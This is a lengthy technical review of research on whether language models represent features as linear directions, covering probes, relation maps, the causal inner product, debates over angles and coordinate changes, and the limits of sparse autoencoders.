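Levinstein and Herrmann's second objection also still applies. Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements, and they accept that they therefore can't distinguish truth from what people commonly believe. One earlier method looked for a direction along which a statement and its opposite are far apart, but that would not help here, because people who believe a statement mostly don't believe its opposite. Truth and common belief differ only for true statements that most people reject, or false ones that most accept.

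There is some reason to expect models to learn something like truth. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements and false ones with false ones, so the truth of earlier statements helped predict what came next. The model memorised individual facts within a few steps, and much later began to separate true from false linearly, which improved its predictions. In such data, though, truth is useful for prediction because it indicates what kind of text the model is processing. A model could make the same predictions by tracking whether the text comes from a reliable source.

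### Relations that one matrix can capture

Relations connect two things, such as Miles Davis and the trumpet, whereas latitude, sentiment and truth are properties of one thing. The word-vector research of 2013 tried to capture relations by adding an offset. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) used a more flexible form, the affine map *o* ≈ *Ws* + *b*, which is a linear transformation plus a constant. Here *s* is the activation vector for the subject at an intermediate layer, and *o* is the last-layer vector from which the model predicts the object. The matrix *W* and vector *b* are the same for all subjects of a given relation.

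The matrix matters because a subject has many other properties. Suppose the first number in a vector indicates a musician's instrument and the second his birthplace, with Miles Davis at (5, 2) and Louis Armstrong at (5, 7). Both should lead to "trumpet", but adding the same offset to both vectors doesn't bring them closer together. A matrix that ignores the second number maps both to the same point.

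Hernandez and colleagues did not fit *W* to labelled answers. They calculated it from the model itself by asking how a tiny change in *s* would change *o*. For a subject *s*₀, with *F* for everything the model computes between the two vectors, this gives

*F*(*s*) ≈ *F*(*s*₀) + *W*(*s* − *s*₀)

where *W* is the matrix of derivatives at *s*₀. They averaged the results over eight subjects and multiplied *W* by a constant to correct for the way transformers rescale their activations. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) observes that one can do this for any differentiable function, however curved. The evidence for linearity is that a map from a few subjects also works for new ones.

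Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, mostly in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and only on facts that the model got right. The relations covered factual knowledge, common sense, language and social stereotypes. They counted the map's prediction as correct if its first token matched that of the model's prediction. For 48% of the relations, the map reproduced the model's answers for most subjects. Adding only an offset worked less well, as did applying the map to the subject's initial vector, before the early layers had added information about the subject.

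For other relations, such as a company's chief executive or the task that a tool performs, the map often failed to predict the answer even though the model itself answered correctly. None of the other linear methods in the comparison did better overall. The model must therefore have had the information, but it apparently computed the answer from the subject in a way that no single affine map could reproduce.

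The successful maps are closer to evidence of use than a probe's accuracy is, because they come from the model's own derivatives. We can also test them directly by trying to make the model output "guitar" instead of "trumpet". We solve for the change in *s* that would produce the required change in *o*, which is *W*⁻¹(*o′* − *o*), and add it to the subject's activations. Hernandez and colleagues report that such edits can control the output. But each map summarises many layers at once, so its success does not mean that the model contains such a matrix.

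Lee and colleagues report that Jack Merullo and colleagues (2025) studied GPT-J and OLMo 7B and related the linearity of a relation to how often its subject and object appear together in the training data. They found linear representations for relations with frequent pairs, such as countries and capitals, but not for those with rare pairs, such as companies and chief executives. This fits the earlier results with vectors computed from word counts. Whether a relation is linear may therefore depend as much on the training data as on the relation itself. Frequency may not be the whole explanation, however, because the two relations differ in other ways too. For example, companies replace their chief executives more often than countries change their capitals.

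### Whether a direction lasts

The 2023 studies used a few model families and examined mostly simple properties. Lee and colleagues list later work that reports linear representations of broader properties, such as Agarwal and colleagues' (2025) study of hallucination, persuasion, pessimism, refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama-2-13b. They count this study both as evidence for the linear representation hypothesis and as one whose methods assume it. The correlates of sycophancy are also harder to specify than those of latitude, so a direction that separates examples of sycophancy may track any of several properties.

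A direction may also change when developers train a model further. In *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), Nabi tested this by comparing Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 1,024 numbers in its residual stream, to a released version trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The inputs were 200 mathematics problems, which call for reasoning, and 200 trivia questions, which call for recall.

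In the original model, a single direction at the best layer classified 99.75% of the inputs correctly, matching a probe that used all 1,024 dimensions. After the further training, a single direction could still make the distinction with 99.5% accuracy, but that direction had changed. The average cosine similarity between the old and new directions was 0.45, an angle of about 63 degrees, and it fell to 0.17 at one layer. For comparison, the directions found by two different methods within the original model had an average similarity of 0.85.

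The distinction is probably not between reasoning and recall. A classifier that was given only which words each question contained was 96% accurate, because mathematics problems and trivia questions use different words. Nabi acknowledges this. Nabi also did not intervene on the model's activations, so the study is about formation only.

Nabi also did not report how well the old direction classifies activations from the new model, which a developer who monitors a model with a fixed probe needs to know. The angle alone does not determine this, because two groups that are far enough apart along one direction can remain completely separate along another at 63 degrees to it.

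## Definitions of linear representation and when two directions are the same

Nabi measured an angle of 63 degrees between a direction in one model and the matching direction in a further-trained version of it. Whether the representation had changed depends on how we define a linear representation and whether angles in activation space are meaningful. Most of the 2023 studies answered neither question. They treated parallel word offsets, accurate probes and effective steering vectors as evidence for a single hypothesis, although these involve different vectors.

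### Word differences, probes and steering vectors

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2024; first released in November 2023) distinguishes three senses of "linear representation". The table shows how each applies to gender.

| Sense | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Subspace | The differences between "king" and "queen", "man" and "woman" and similar pairs are parallel |
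| Measurement | A linear probe gives the probability that the next word is feminine |
| Intervention | Adding a vector makes feminine words more probable and changes nothing else |

Their theory describes the last step of a language model. The model turns a context *x*, such as "Long live the", into the activation vector λ(*x*) that leaves its last layer. It also has a vector γ(*y*) for every word *y* that it could produce next. The probability of *y* is proportional to exp(λ(*x*) · γ(*y*)), a formula known as the softmax. When we compare two words, only the difference between their vectors matters:

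log [*P*(queen) / *P*(king)] = λ(*x*) · [γ(queen) − γ(king)]

Park and colleagues define a concept as anything about the output that can change in isolation. They specify each concept with counterfactual pairs, words that differ only in that concept. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely regardless of the other. Gender and language are separable, because English and French each have a word for a king and a word for a queen. Changing English to French and changing English to Russian are not separable, because no word can be in both French and Russian.

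Suppose the four words have these invented vectors:

| | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| Male | king (1, 2) | roi (2, 3) |
| Female | queen (3, 2) | reine (4, 3) |

The difference for gender is (2, 0) in both languages, and the difference for language is (1, 1) for both sexes. If a context has the vector (−1, 0.5), its dot product with (2, 0) is −2, so "king" is e², or about 7.4, times as probable as "queen". The shared difference therefore works as a probe for gender. Park and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the differences for a concept are parallel, so the subspace sense leads to the measurement sense. A probe fitted to text may behave differently. If French text were disproportionately about men, the probe could learn to use language as a clue to gender, which the word difference would not do.

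As in the "cat" and "happy" example, steering requires a different vector from reading. Adding the reading vector, (2, 0), to the context vector raises the log odds of "queen" against "king" by 4, but it also raises the log odds of "roi" against "king" by 2, so the model becomes more likely to answer in French. Adding (2, −2) has the same effect on gender and none on language, since 2 × 1 − 2 × 1 = 0. Park and colleagues show that, in general, a steering vector must have a positive dot product with the word difference for its own concept and a zero dot product with those for all separable concepts.

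### An inner product from the vocabulary

Park and colleagues calculate the steering vector from the word vectors rather than from pairs of contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England", because it is hard to find pairs that change the probabilities for one concept only. This requires choosing an inner product, a rule that multiplies two vectors to give a number and so determines lengths and angles. The dot product is a familiar example.

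Training does not favor the dot product. Suppose we double the first entry of every word vector and halve the second, then halve the first entry of every context vector and double the second. The products λ(*x*) · γ(*y*) and all the probabilities stay the same. But the differences for gender and language become (4, 0) and (2, 0.5), and the ordinary angle between them falls from 45 to 14 degrees. More generally, we can multiply the word vectors by any invertible matrix *A* without changing the probabilities, as long as we multiply the context vectors by the inverse transpose of *A*.

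Park and colleagues therefore look for a causal inner product, defined as one that makes separable concepts perpendicular. They assume that if we pick a word at random from the vocabulary, its value for one concept tells us nothing about its value for a separable one. Learning that a word is French, for example, does not tell us whether it refers to a man or a woman. The assumption concerns the vocabulary, not running text, where the two could be correlated. From this they derive a suitable inner product:

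⟨*u*, *v*⟩ = *u* · Cov(γ)⁻¹*v*

Here Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors, which measures how much each entry varies across the vocabulary and how the entries vary together. For our four words, its rows are (1.25, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25), and the rows of its inverse are (1, −1) and (−1, 5). Multiplying the inverse by the gender difference (2, 0) gives (2, −2), the steering vector we wanted. Multiplying it by the language difference gives (0, 4), whose dot product with (2, 0) is zero, so the two concepts are perpendicular. If we stretch the coordinates as before, the covariance matrix changes too, and the concepts stay perpendicular.

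The theory unifies the three senses by using the covariance matrix to convert a word difference, which serves as a probe, into the corresponding steering vector. But the proof requires as many mutually separable concepts as the space has dimensions, which is 4,096 for the model that Park and colleagues tested.

The requirement that separable concepts be perpendicular also doesn't determine a unique inner product. If we replace the 5 in the example with a 2, gender and language are still perpendicular, but the difference between "king" and "reine", which combines both concepts, now makes an angle of 27 degrees with gender instead of 45. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principle for choosing among these inner products and use the inverse covariance because it is simple. Angles between concepts that are not separable are therefore partly a matter of convention.

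### The LLaMA-2 experiments

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7b. Twenty-two came from the BATS analogy test, four were pairs of languages, and one contrasted common words with rarer synonyms, such as "bad" and "terrible". Each word had to be a single token, which excluded words such as "princess" and left 4 to 63 pairs per concept.

For each pair, they calculated the concept's average direction from the other pairs and measured how far the pair's own difference lay along it. For 26 of the 27 concepts, these differences aligned with that direction much more closely than the differences between 100,000 random word pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts, such as "bus" and "seats".

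The relation between things and their colours, such as "ant" and "black", passed the test, even though replacing a thing with its colour changes more than one respect. The same is true of replacing a bus with its seats, one of its many parts, so this may not be why the relation between things and their parts failed. The work of Fournier and colleagues suggests another explanation. Colour words may all lie in one region of the space, as the capitals did in the France and China example, whereas words for parts are more varied. Testing this would require replacing the random pairs with shuffled ones, such as "ant" with the colour of something else.

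The measurement test used passages from French and Spanish Wikipedia. The French-to-Spanish direction, which Park and colleagues calculated only from the vectors of translated words, separated the two sets of passages, but the gender direction did not. This is good evidence that differences between the vectors of output words can serve as probes for contexts.

For the intervention test, they wrote 15 contexts in which the model's most likely next word was "king" and added growing multiples of the gender steering vector. The log odds of "queen" against "king" rose, while those of "King" against "king" barely changed. After "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely word at a multiple of 0.2. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the most likely word at 0.4 was "woman", with "queen" second. Because the log odds are dot products with λ(*x*), adding a fixed vector to λ(*x*) shifts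 them by the same amount in every context, so the 15 contexts are not independent tests of the log odds. The experiment does support using the covariance matrix, because the steering vector computed with it had little effect on capitalization.

Most separable concepts were also nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product. In LLaMA-2, this was mostly true under the ordinary dot product too, which surprised Park and colleagues. The causal inner product still did better in some cases; for example, it removed large overlaps between word frequency and many unrelated concepts. In Google's Gemma-2B, only the causal inner product reflected the relations between concepts.

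### Categories, hierarchies and random vectors

Many concepts have no natural opposite. We can change "king" to "queen", but no word differs from "dog" only in not being an animal. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to such cases in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They represent a feature such as "is an animal" by a vector with a definite length, and a category by the shape whose corners are the vectors of its members. For simple categories this shape is a simplex, which is a triangle for three members and a tetrahedron for four.

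In a hierarchy of concepts, the step from a category to a subcategory can be perpendicular to the category's own vector. Suppose "animal" is (2, 0), "mammal" is (2, 1) and "bird" is (2, −1). The step from "animal" to "mammal" is (0, 1), which is perpendicular to "animal". Moving in that direction changes what kind of animal the word denotes without affecting whether it denotes an animal. Park and colleagues tested this pattern in Gemma on 957 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and also report results for LLaMA-3.

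Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues objected in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025) that these patterns appear almost everywhere, even where they shouldn't. This is partly because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. Their cosine similarity averages zero, and its typical size in *d* dimensions is 1/√*d*, or about 0.016 in the 4,096 dimensions of LLaMA-2-7b. We would therefore expect a cosine near zero between the vectors for two concepts even if the model had learned nothing about how they relate.

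The causal inner product adds to the effect. Using it amounts to whitening the word vectors, or transforming them so that they vary equally in every direction. If a model had at least as many dimensions as words, whitening could make every word perpendicular to every other, and any hierarchy we invented would then have the predicted geometry. For example, let "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly" be (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and treat them as a category whose vector is their average, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). The vector from the category to "toaster" is (⅔, −⅓, −⅓), and its dot product with the category vector is zero. Real models have more words than dimensions, so the result holds only approximately.

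Golechha and colleagues checked this with the original code. Categories of unrelated words formed simplices and showed the same perpendicular hierarchy as the animal categories. The animal categories still did both when the researchers replaced the trained word vectors with random ones. They also found that words for joy had readings centred on zero along the direction for sadness, where we might expect negative readings.

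These controls show that perpendicular hierarchies and simplices are not evidence of what a model has learned. They don't affect the finding that word differences for the same concept are parallel, or the tests of measurement and intervention. Random vectors wouldn't explain why, in LLaMA-2, related concepts such as different verb endings had clearly similar directions. But some of that similarity may come from shared words. The differences "accepts" − "accept" and "accepted" − "accept" both subtract the same vector, so they would have a cosine similarity of 0.5 even if the three word vectors were perpendicular and equal in length.

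Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, tested the causal inner product in a different way. They mapped a concept's direction from one language's space into another's and compared it with the direction calculated there. If the covariance matrix captures how concepts relate, whitening both spaces first should improve the match. As a control, they also whitened with a matrix that stretches the space by the same amounts but in random directions. Across 17 models and four language pairs, whitening with the real matrix beat plain alignment in 50.3% of cases, and whitening with the randomised one in 51.0%. Neither made a meaningful difference. Park and colleagues had not claimed that the inner product would help move concepts between languages, so this result shows a limit to its usefulness but does not refute their theorems.

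Acharya and colleagues also found that differences between activation vectors lay mainly in directions along which the output word vectors vary little, while differences between output word vectors lay mainly in high-variance directions. They suggest that a model may store meaning in directions where changing it disturbs grammar less. We would also expect this contrast from Park and colleagues' formula, because multiplying a word difference by the inverse covariance shrinks its parts along high-variance directions and enlarges the rest.

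### Beyond the last layer

All of these theorems depend on the softmax formula, which applies only to the vector that leaves the last layer. Park and colleagues note that they do not address intermediate layers. Lee and colleagues stress that this is awkward for researchers who cite the theorems to support probing or steering, because the clearest evidence for linear representations comes from the middle of the network. For example, sentiment steering works best in the middle layers, while several of the best-known nonlinear representations come from last layers, and nobody has explained this pattern.

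Lee and colleagues offer a way to connect the senses at any layer. Adding a feature's vector to the activations always raises the reading along that vector. But as in the film-review layer, a change in the reading need not change the model's output.

Relying on counterfactual word pairs is also restrictive. Golechha and colleagues point out that no pair of single tokens differs only in sycophancy or truthfulness. One pair can also belong to several concepts, since "king" and "queen" differ both in gender and as playing cards. The extension to categories does not need opposites, but it still covers only the last layer.

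### Why training might produce directions

The softmax may also help explain why directions arise. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024), Jiang and colleagues analysed how the softmax and cross-entropy promote linear structure in the last layer. Cross-entropy is the usual training penalty for giving the actual next word a low probability.

A simplified argument shows how this could happen. Suppose that in every context the odds of "queen" against "king" equal those of "actress" against "actor", because both depend only on the evidence about gender. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the differences between the word vectors in the two pairs. A model that predicts the text perfectly must satisfy λ(*x*) · δ₁ = λ(*x*) · δ₂, so λ(*x*) · (δ₁ − δ₂) = 0, for every context *x*. If the context vectors λ(*x*) span the whole space, only the zero vector has a dot product of zero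 with all of them, so δ₁ and δ₂ must be equal. In real text the two odds differ, since a queen can also be a chess piece, and the word differences can be only roughly parallel.

On this argument, the regularity comes from the text, and the softmax turns it into a direction. This fits the finding that relations tend to be linear when their subjects and objects often appear together in the training data. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) similarly traces the geometry of hierarchies to co-occurrence. Lee and colleagues mention a more speculative idea, that networks tend to form representations from which they can retrieve information with little computation. They regard the general question as open.

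Related research examines whether linearity could be an accident of a particular training run. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, describes an "all-or-none" theorem from 2024. Under certain conditions, if two models assign the same probabilities to every text, then either both have a given linear property or neither does. Because the models use a softmax, equal probabilities imply equal dot products between each context vector and each difference between two word vectors. With enough varied words and contexts, the vectors of one model must then be an invertible linear transformation of those of the other. Such a transformation keeps parallel vectors parallel, though it can change lengths and angles. The theorem does not cover models whose probabilities are merely similar, and no two real models assign exactly the same probabilities to every text.

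### A model, a layer, a feature and a dataset

The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis is that all the features a network uses are directions. A single feature that is not a direction would refute it, and researchers have since reported features that lie on circles. The problem with the weak form, that some features are directions, is that one success establishes it and no number of failures can refute it.

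Lee and colleagues also doubt that successes generalise. Evidence about one feature is not evidence about another, even if they share a name. Park and colleagues used "gender" for the difference between words such as "king" and "queen", while researchers at Anthropic used it for a bias that appears in sentences about nurses. Also, while physicists can accumulate evidence about the same universe, each new language model has new activation spaces.

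Statistical tests do not avoid the difficulty. In one study that Lee and colleagues describe, researchers compared embeddings with versions in which they had shuffled attributes such as age and occupation. They found that the real pairings were more linear than the shuffled ones. This rules out random pairings, but a representation can be more linear than chance and still not be linear.

Lee and colleagues therefore propose, in their survey of September 2026, that every claim name a model *M*, a location *l* in it, a feature *f* and a distribution *D* of inputs. They then define two separate claims. The claim about formation is that there are weights *W* and a constant *b* for which the average error over *D* is at most ε:

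E[loss(*W*·emb(*x*) + *b*, *f*(*x*))] ≤ ε

Here emb(*x*) is the activation vector for input *x* at the chosen location, and ε is a tolerance that the researcher sets. The claim about use is that a specified intervention on this vector changes the model's output in the corresponding way.

At layer 6, tested on new random games with an error tolerance of 0.02, the Othello network linearly represents which player owns each disc (error 0.004) but not the disc's colour (error about 0.25). If another feature fails this test, nobody can dismiss the failure by saying that the hypothesis was only about "some" features and not that one.

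The definition of formation is closer to what Garg and colleagues call linear accessibility than to linear representation, and it does not exclude a probe that has merely memorised its labels. A claim about use must also specify which vector the experimenter adds, because Marks and Tegmark's probes and differences of averages had very different effects on Llama-2-13b.

### Which changes of coordinates leave a representation the same

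Even a claim with all these details can depend on the coordinates in which we write the activations. Fodor and Lepore had pressed Churchland to say when two people's spaces have the same dimensions. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, ask which changes of coordinates leave a representation the same. A group is a collection of transformations that we can combine and undo. Yao and colleagues argue that researchers who choose different groups are testing different hypotheses, even when they all speak of "directions".

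Consider a two-unit layer where the steering vector *v* and the probe *w* are both (1, 1). We change coordinates by multiplying every activation vector by the matrix *A* = diag(2, ½), which doubles the first entry and halves the second, and we adjust the later weights so the network's outputs stay the same.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Activation vector for one input | (3, 1) | (6, ½) |
| Steering vector *v* | (1, 1) | (2, ½) |
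| Probe *w* | (1, 1) | (½, 2) |
| Probe's reading of the activation vector | 4 | 4 |
| Effect of steering on the reading, *w* · *v* | 2 | 2 |
| Cosine similarity of *v* and *w* | 1 | 0.47 |

The steering vector changes from *v* to *Av*, just as the activations do, because we add it to them. The probe has to change from *w* to *A*⁻ᵀ*w* so that its readings stay the same. If *A* is diagonal, this divides each entry of the probe by the number that multiplies the corresponding activation. The dot product of probe and steering vector is still ½ × 2 + 2 × ½ = 2, but both vectors now have a squared length of 4.25, so their cosine similarity is 2/4.25, or about 0.47. The probe and steering vector therefore have identical directions in one network and quite different ones in the other, although the two networks behave identically.

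Using the probe itself as the steering vector causes the same problem. In the new coordinates, we would add (½, 2), which corresponds to adding (¼, 4) in the old ones instead of (1, 1). Steering along the probe is therefore a different intervention in each of the two networks. Yao and colleagues prove that, in two or more dimensions, no nonzero rule for converting probes into steering vectors is consistent under every invertible change of coordinates. We need an inner product to convert them, and Park and colleagues propose one for the last layer.

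What researchers can claim depends on the changes they allow:

| Allowed changes of coordinates | What stays the same | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Any invertible linear transformation, plus a shift | which differences are parallel; the dimension of a subspace | angles and lengths |
| Rotations, reflections, uniform scaling and shifts | also angles and cosine similarities | lengths |
| Rotations, reflections and shifts | also lengths and distances | the activations of individual units |

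Claims that hold in the top row are the strongest because they remain true under the most changes. One of them is the claim that word pairs have parallel offsets. Cosine comparisons, such as the one between the five sentiment directions, belong in the second row, as does Laakso and Cottrell's correlation between distances. Multiplying one unit's activation by ten could therefore change that correlation without changing what the network did.

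How a direction changes when we transform the activations also depends on the method used to find it. If we multiply the activations by any invertible matrix, the difference between two averages is multiplied by the same matrix. This isn't generally true of the direction in which activations vary most, because stretching the space can make a different direction the most variable. Yao and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state which transformations they allow, what kind of object they have found, what procedure found it, and what property they claim it has. Researchers should also say where in the network they read the activations.

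Some of the allowed changes are built into the architecture, so researchers are not entirely free to choose them. An attention head weights each earlier token using the dot product of a query vector from the current token and a key vector from the earlier one. If we double the first entry of every query and halve the first entry of every key, the dot products stay the same. But the perpendicular keys (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (½, 1) and (½, −1), which have a cosine similarity of −0.6. Many models also rotate queries and keys according to their position in the text, which rules out some of these changes, but the remaining ones can still alter cosines.

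KeyDiff, a method for saving memory, uses the cosine similarity between keys to decide which ones to discard, so two networks that compute the same function could discard different tokens. Yao and colleagues dispute that the cosines explain why the method works well, but not that it does. They propose replacing cosine similarity with the average squared difference between two keys' dot products with a query, which is the same in both networks.

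Angles are less arbitrary in the residual stream, because changing the queries and keys in this way does not affect it. Transformers also rescale the residual stream according to its overall size before each layer uses it, and stretching the space would change that size by different factors for different vectors. Lengths there therefore matter somewhat to the network's computation. Even so, Nabi's 63 degrees could reflect a change of coordinates during further training, a change in what the model represents, or both.

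Some analyses change their assumption about whether a vector's length matters. Andy Arditi and colleagues found a vector for a model's refusal to answer harmful requests. They added it to the activations, an intervention that depends on its length, and also removed the activations' component along it, which depends only on its direction. Both interventions worked, and they reported both as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues accept both results but hold that they concern different mathematical objects. Turner and colleagues' steering coefficient raises a similar issue. They did not rescale the difference between their two prompts' activations, so the same coefficient adds a longer vector when that difference is larger.

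One might object that training produces one particular set of weights, whose angles are facts about the actual network. Yao and colleagues agree, but reply that these facts belong to those weights and not to the function the network computes. Researchers should show that the angles are stable across training runs before they generalise. Another objection is that the proposal only relabels assumptions researchers already make. In reply, Yao and colleagues cite the dispute about perpendicular concepts. Once Park and colleagues had stated their inner product, Golechha and colleagues could test whether the choice of inner product produced the perpendicularity by itself.

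## Sparse autoencoders and the search for a single list of features

Researchers who use word pairs, labelled examples or contrasting prompts to find a direction must first choose a property to look for, and the Othello studies showed how easily they can miss a direction by choosing the wrong property. Sparse autoencoders instead extract a long list of directions from a model's activations without labels, and researchers then try to work out what each direction represents. Many hoped that a long enough list would contain every feature the model uses.

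### Rebuilding activations from a few directions

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that receives the activation vectors of one layer of a language model and learns to rebuild them. It works in three steps:

1. The encoder is a layer of ReLU units, with weight matrix *E* and biases *b*, that receives the activation vector *a*: *f* = ReLU(*Ea* + *b*).
2. The result, *f*, is the code. It has many more entries than *a*, often tens of thousands, but for any one input nearly all of them are zero.
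3. The decoder computes *a′* = *Df* + *c*. Each column of *D* is a direction, so apart from the constants *c*, the rebuilt vector is a sum of directions, each multiplied by its entry in the code.

Training adjusts the matrices and constants to minimise the loss

|*a* − *a′*|² + λ*S*(*f*)

The first term is the reconstruction error. *S*(*f*) is a penalty for codes that are not sparse, usually the sum of the entries, and λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accurate reconstruction. Researchers keep the decoder directions at length one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without making the code sparser, by lengthening the directions and shrinking the entries. They call the full set of directions a dictionary. A latent is an entry of the code together with its encoder and decoder vectors.

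An autoencoder for the film-review layer might have three latents, with directions (0.6, 0.8), (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6).

| Review | Activations | Favourable | Formal | Informal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accomplished film | (8, −1) | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| "loved it" | (0, 5) | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Tedious film | (7, −4) | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| "want my money back" | (−1, 2) | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Formality needs two latents because a code entry can't be negative. The dictionary rebuilds every review exactly; for example, 4 × (0.6, 0.8) + 3 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (0, 5). In practice, the penalty would make the entries a little too small. For a feature of strength 4, the loss (4 − *f*)² + λ*f* is lowest at *f* = 4 − λ/2. TopK autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the *k* largest entries.

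The decoder can only add up fixed directions, so an autoencoder describes any activations as a sum of directions, whether or not the network represents anything that way. Researchers who use one are therefore assuming the linear representation hypothesis instead of testing it, and Lee and colleagues list many sparse autoencoder studies among those that take the hypothesis for granted. A small reconstruction error is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because a dictionary with one direction for every training input would reconstruct every input perfectly.

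### The first dictionaries

In 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on small language models such as Pythia-70M and found latents that people could interpret, including one for words beginning with "w". In the same year, Trenton Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. Adly Templeton and colleagues (2024) extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, using autoencoders with up to 34 million latents. They found latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, security flaws in code, deception and sycophancy. When they increased the activation of the bridge latent, the model's answers turned towards the bridge, so later layers respond to that latent's direction.

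Researchers label a latent by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. Alternatively, they ask a language model to describe what those texts have in common, then check whether the description predicts the latent's activity on other texts. Some hoped that a complete set of labelled latents would let them check a model for dangerous properties, for example to confirm that it would never lie.

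This plan requires more than a collection of interpretable directions. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where "atomic" means that the units do not break down into smaller ones.

### The same activations, two dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether the learned features are unique by training two autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Both had 32,768 latents and received the same activations from Pythia-160M in the same order. Since latents have no fixed order, Paulo and Belrose paired each latent in one autoencoder with one in the other using an algorithm that maximizes the average cosine similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching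 by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

By this standard, the two autoencoders shared only 42% of their latents. For autoencoders with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Differences in coordinates can't explain this, because the autoencoders in each comparison describe the same activations.

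The unshared latents were on average harder to interpret, but many had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The latent paired with it in the other autoencoder had a cosine similarity to it of about 0.1 and responded to single characters inside longer words. Someone who trained only that second autoencoder might never have learned that the model distinguishes such citations. Even with nine autoencoders, about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

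Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the loss function, which has many local optima, or solutions that no small change can improve. Longer training increased the overlap between autoencoders, larger dictionaries reduced it, and autoencoders with a sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK ones. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries and a sparsity penalty, had found that more than 90% of latents were shared. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from the autoencoders and not from the language model. The model could still have a single list of features, with each autoencoder recovering part of it, but a researcher with one dictionary would not know which latents belong to that list.

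### What happens in larger dictionaries

Bricken and colleagues found that a larger dictionary replaced their single base64 latent with three, for letters, digits and encoded text. Researchers call this feature splitting. In a related problem, absorption, a general latent stays inactive on some inputs it should cover because a more specific latent has taken over its role. Suppose that "begins with L" and "lion" have perpendicular directions of length one, and the word "lion" contains both at strength 1. Two latents can rebuild the vector with a total penalty of 2. If the direction of the "lion" latent moves halfway towards "begins with L", that latent can rebuild the vector alone at a strength of √2, which lowers the penalty to about 1.4. The general latent is then inactive on "lion", so it no longer detects every word that begins with L.

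In the film-review layer, a fourth latent would allow each review to have its own direction, such as (0.99, −0.12) for the accomplished film. The reconstruction would still be perfect, but the average penalty would fall from 7.5 to 5.8, so training would favour the larger dictionary. That dictionary would no longer contain a direction for a favourable verdict, even if a later unit with weights 0.6 and 0.8 responds to exactly that direction. The loss depends only on the activations, not on how the network uses them.

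Leask and colleagues studied the effect of dictionary size using eight autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. They added latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the latent had supplied missing information. If it got worse, the smaller dictionary already contained that information, and the reconstruction now included it twice. Most latents with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller dictionary improved the reconstruction. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 fell below this threshold, including one for "make sure". The smallest dictionary was therefore incomplete, and not just a coarser version of the next.

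To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" rebuilt 49,152 directions from a dictionary of 2,304, using about four dictionary entries for each. The latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts and of five possible latents, GPT-4o-mini chose the right latent 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of ordinary autoencoders similar in size to the meta-SAE, which suggests that some latents in large dictionaries are combinations of latents in small ones.

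However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The rest could include something specific to Einstein, which no list of general properties would capture. The experiment shows that the Einstein direction overlaps with the directions for science and Germany, but it doesn't show that the network builds it from them or that later layers read the parts separately.

A plain linear probe is often a better tool than a sparse autoencoder when researchers can name the property in advance. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2026) cites growing evidence that sparse autoencoders often do worse than linear baselines. We might expect this, because a probe learns from labels for that property, while an autoencoder may have split the property between several latents or absorbed part of it into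 others. But researchers can't use a probe to find a property they haven't thought of.

### A case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, who had earlier proved how many linearly readable features a layer can hold, argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) that a unique list may exist after all. They assume that each activation vector is a sum of feature directions with positive strengths, that at most *K* features are present at once, and that the directions differ enough for the vector to determine the strengths. They also assume that the inputs are varied enough for every combination of *K* features to occur in many different proportions. Under these assumptions, they prove that any other dictionary that describes the activations exactly must either be at least as large or use at least 2*K* directions for some inputs. No dictionary can describe the activations exactly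 with fewer than *K* directions per input.

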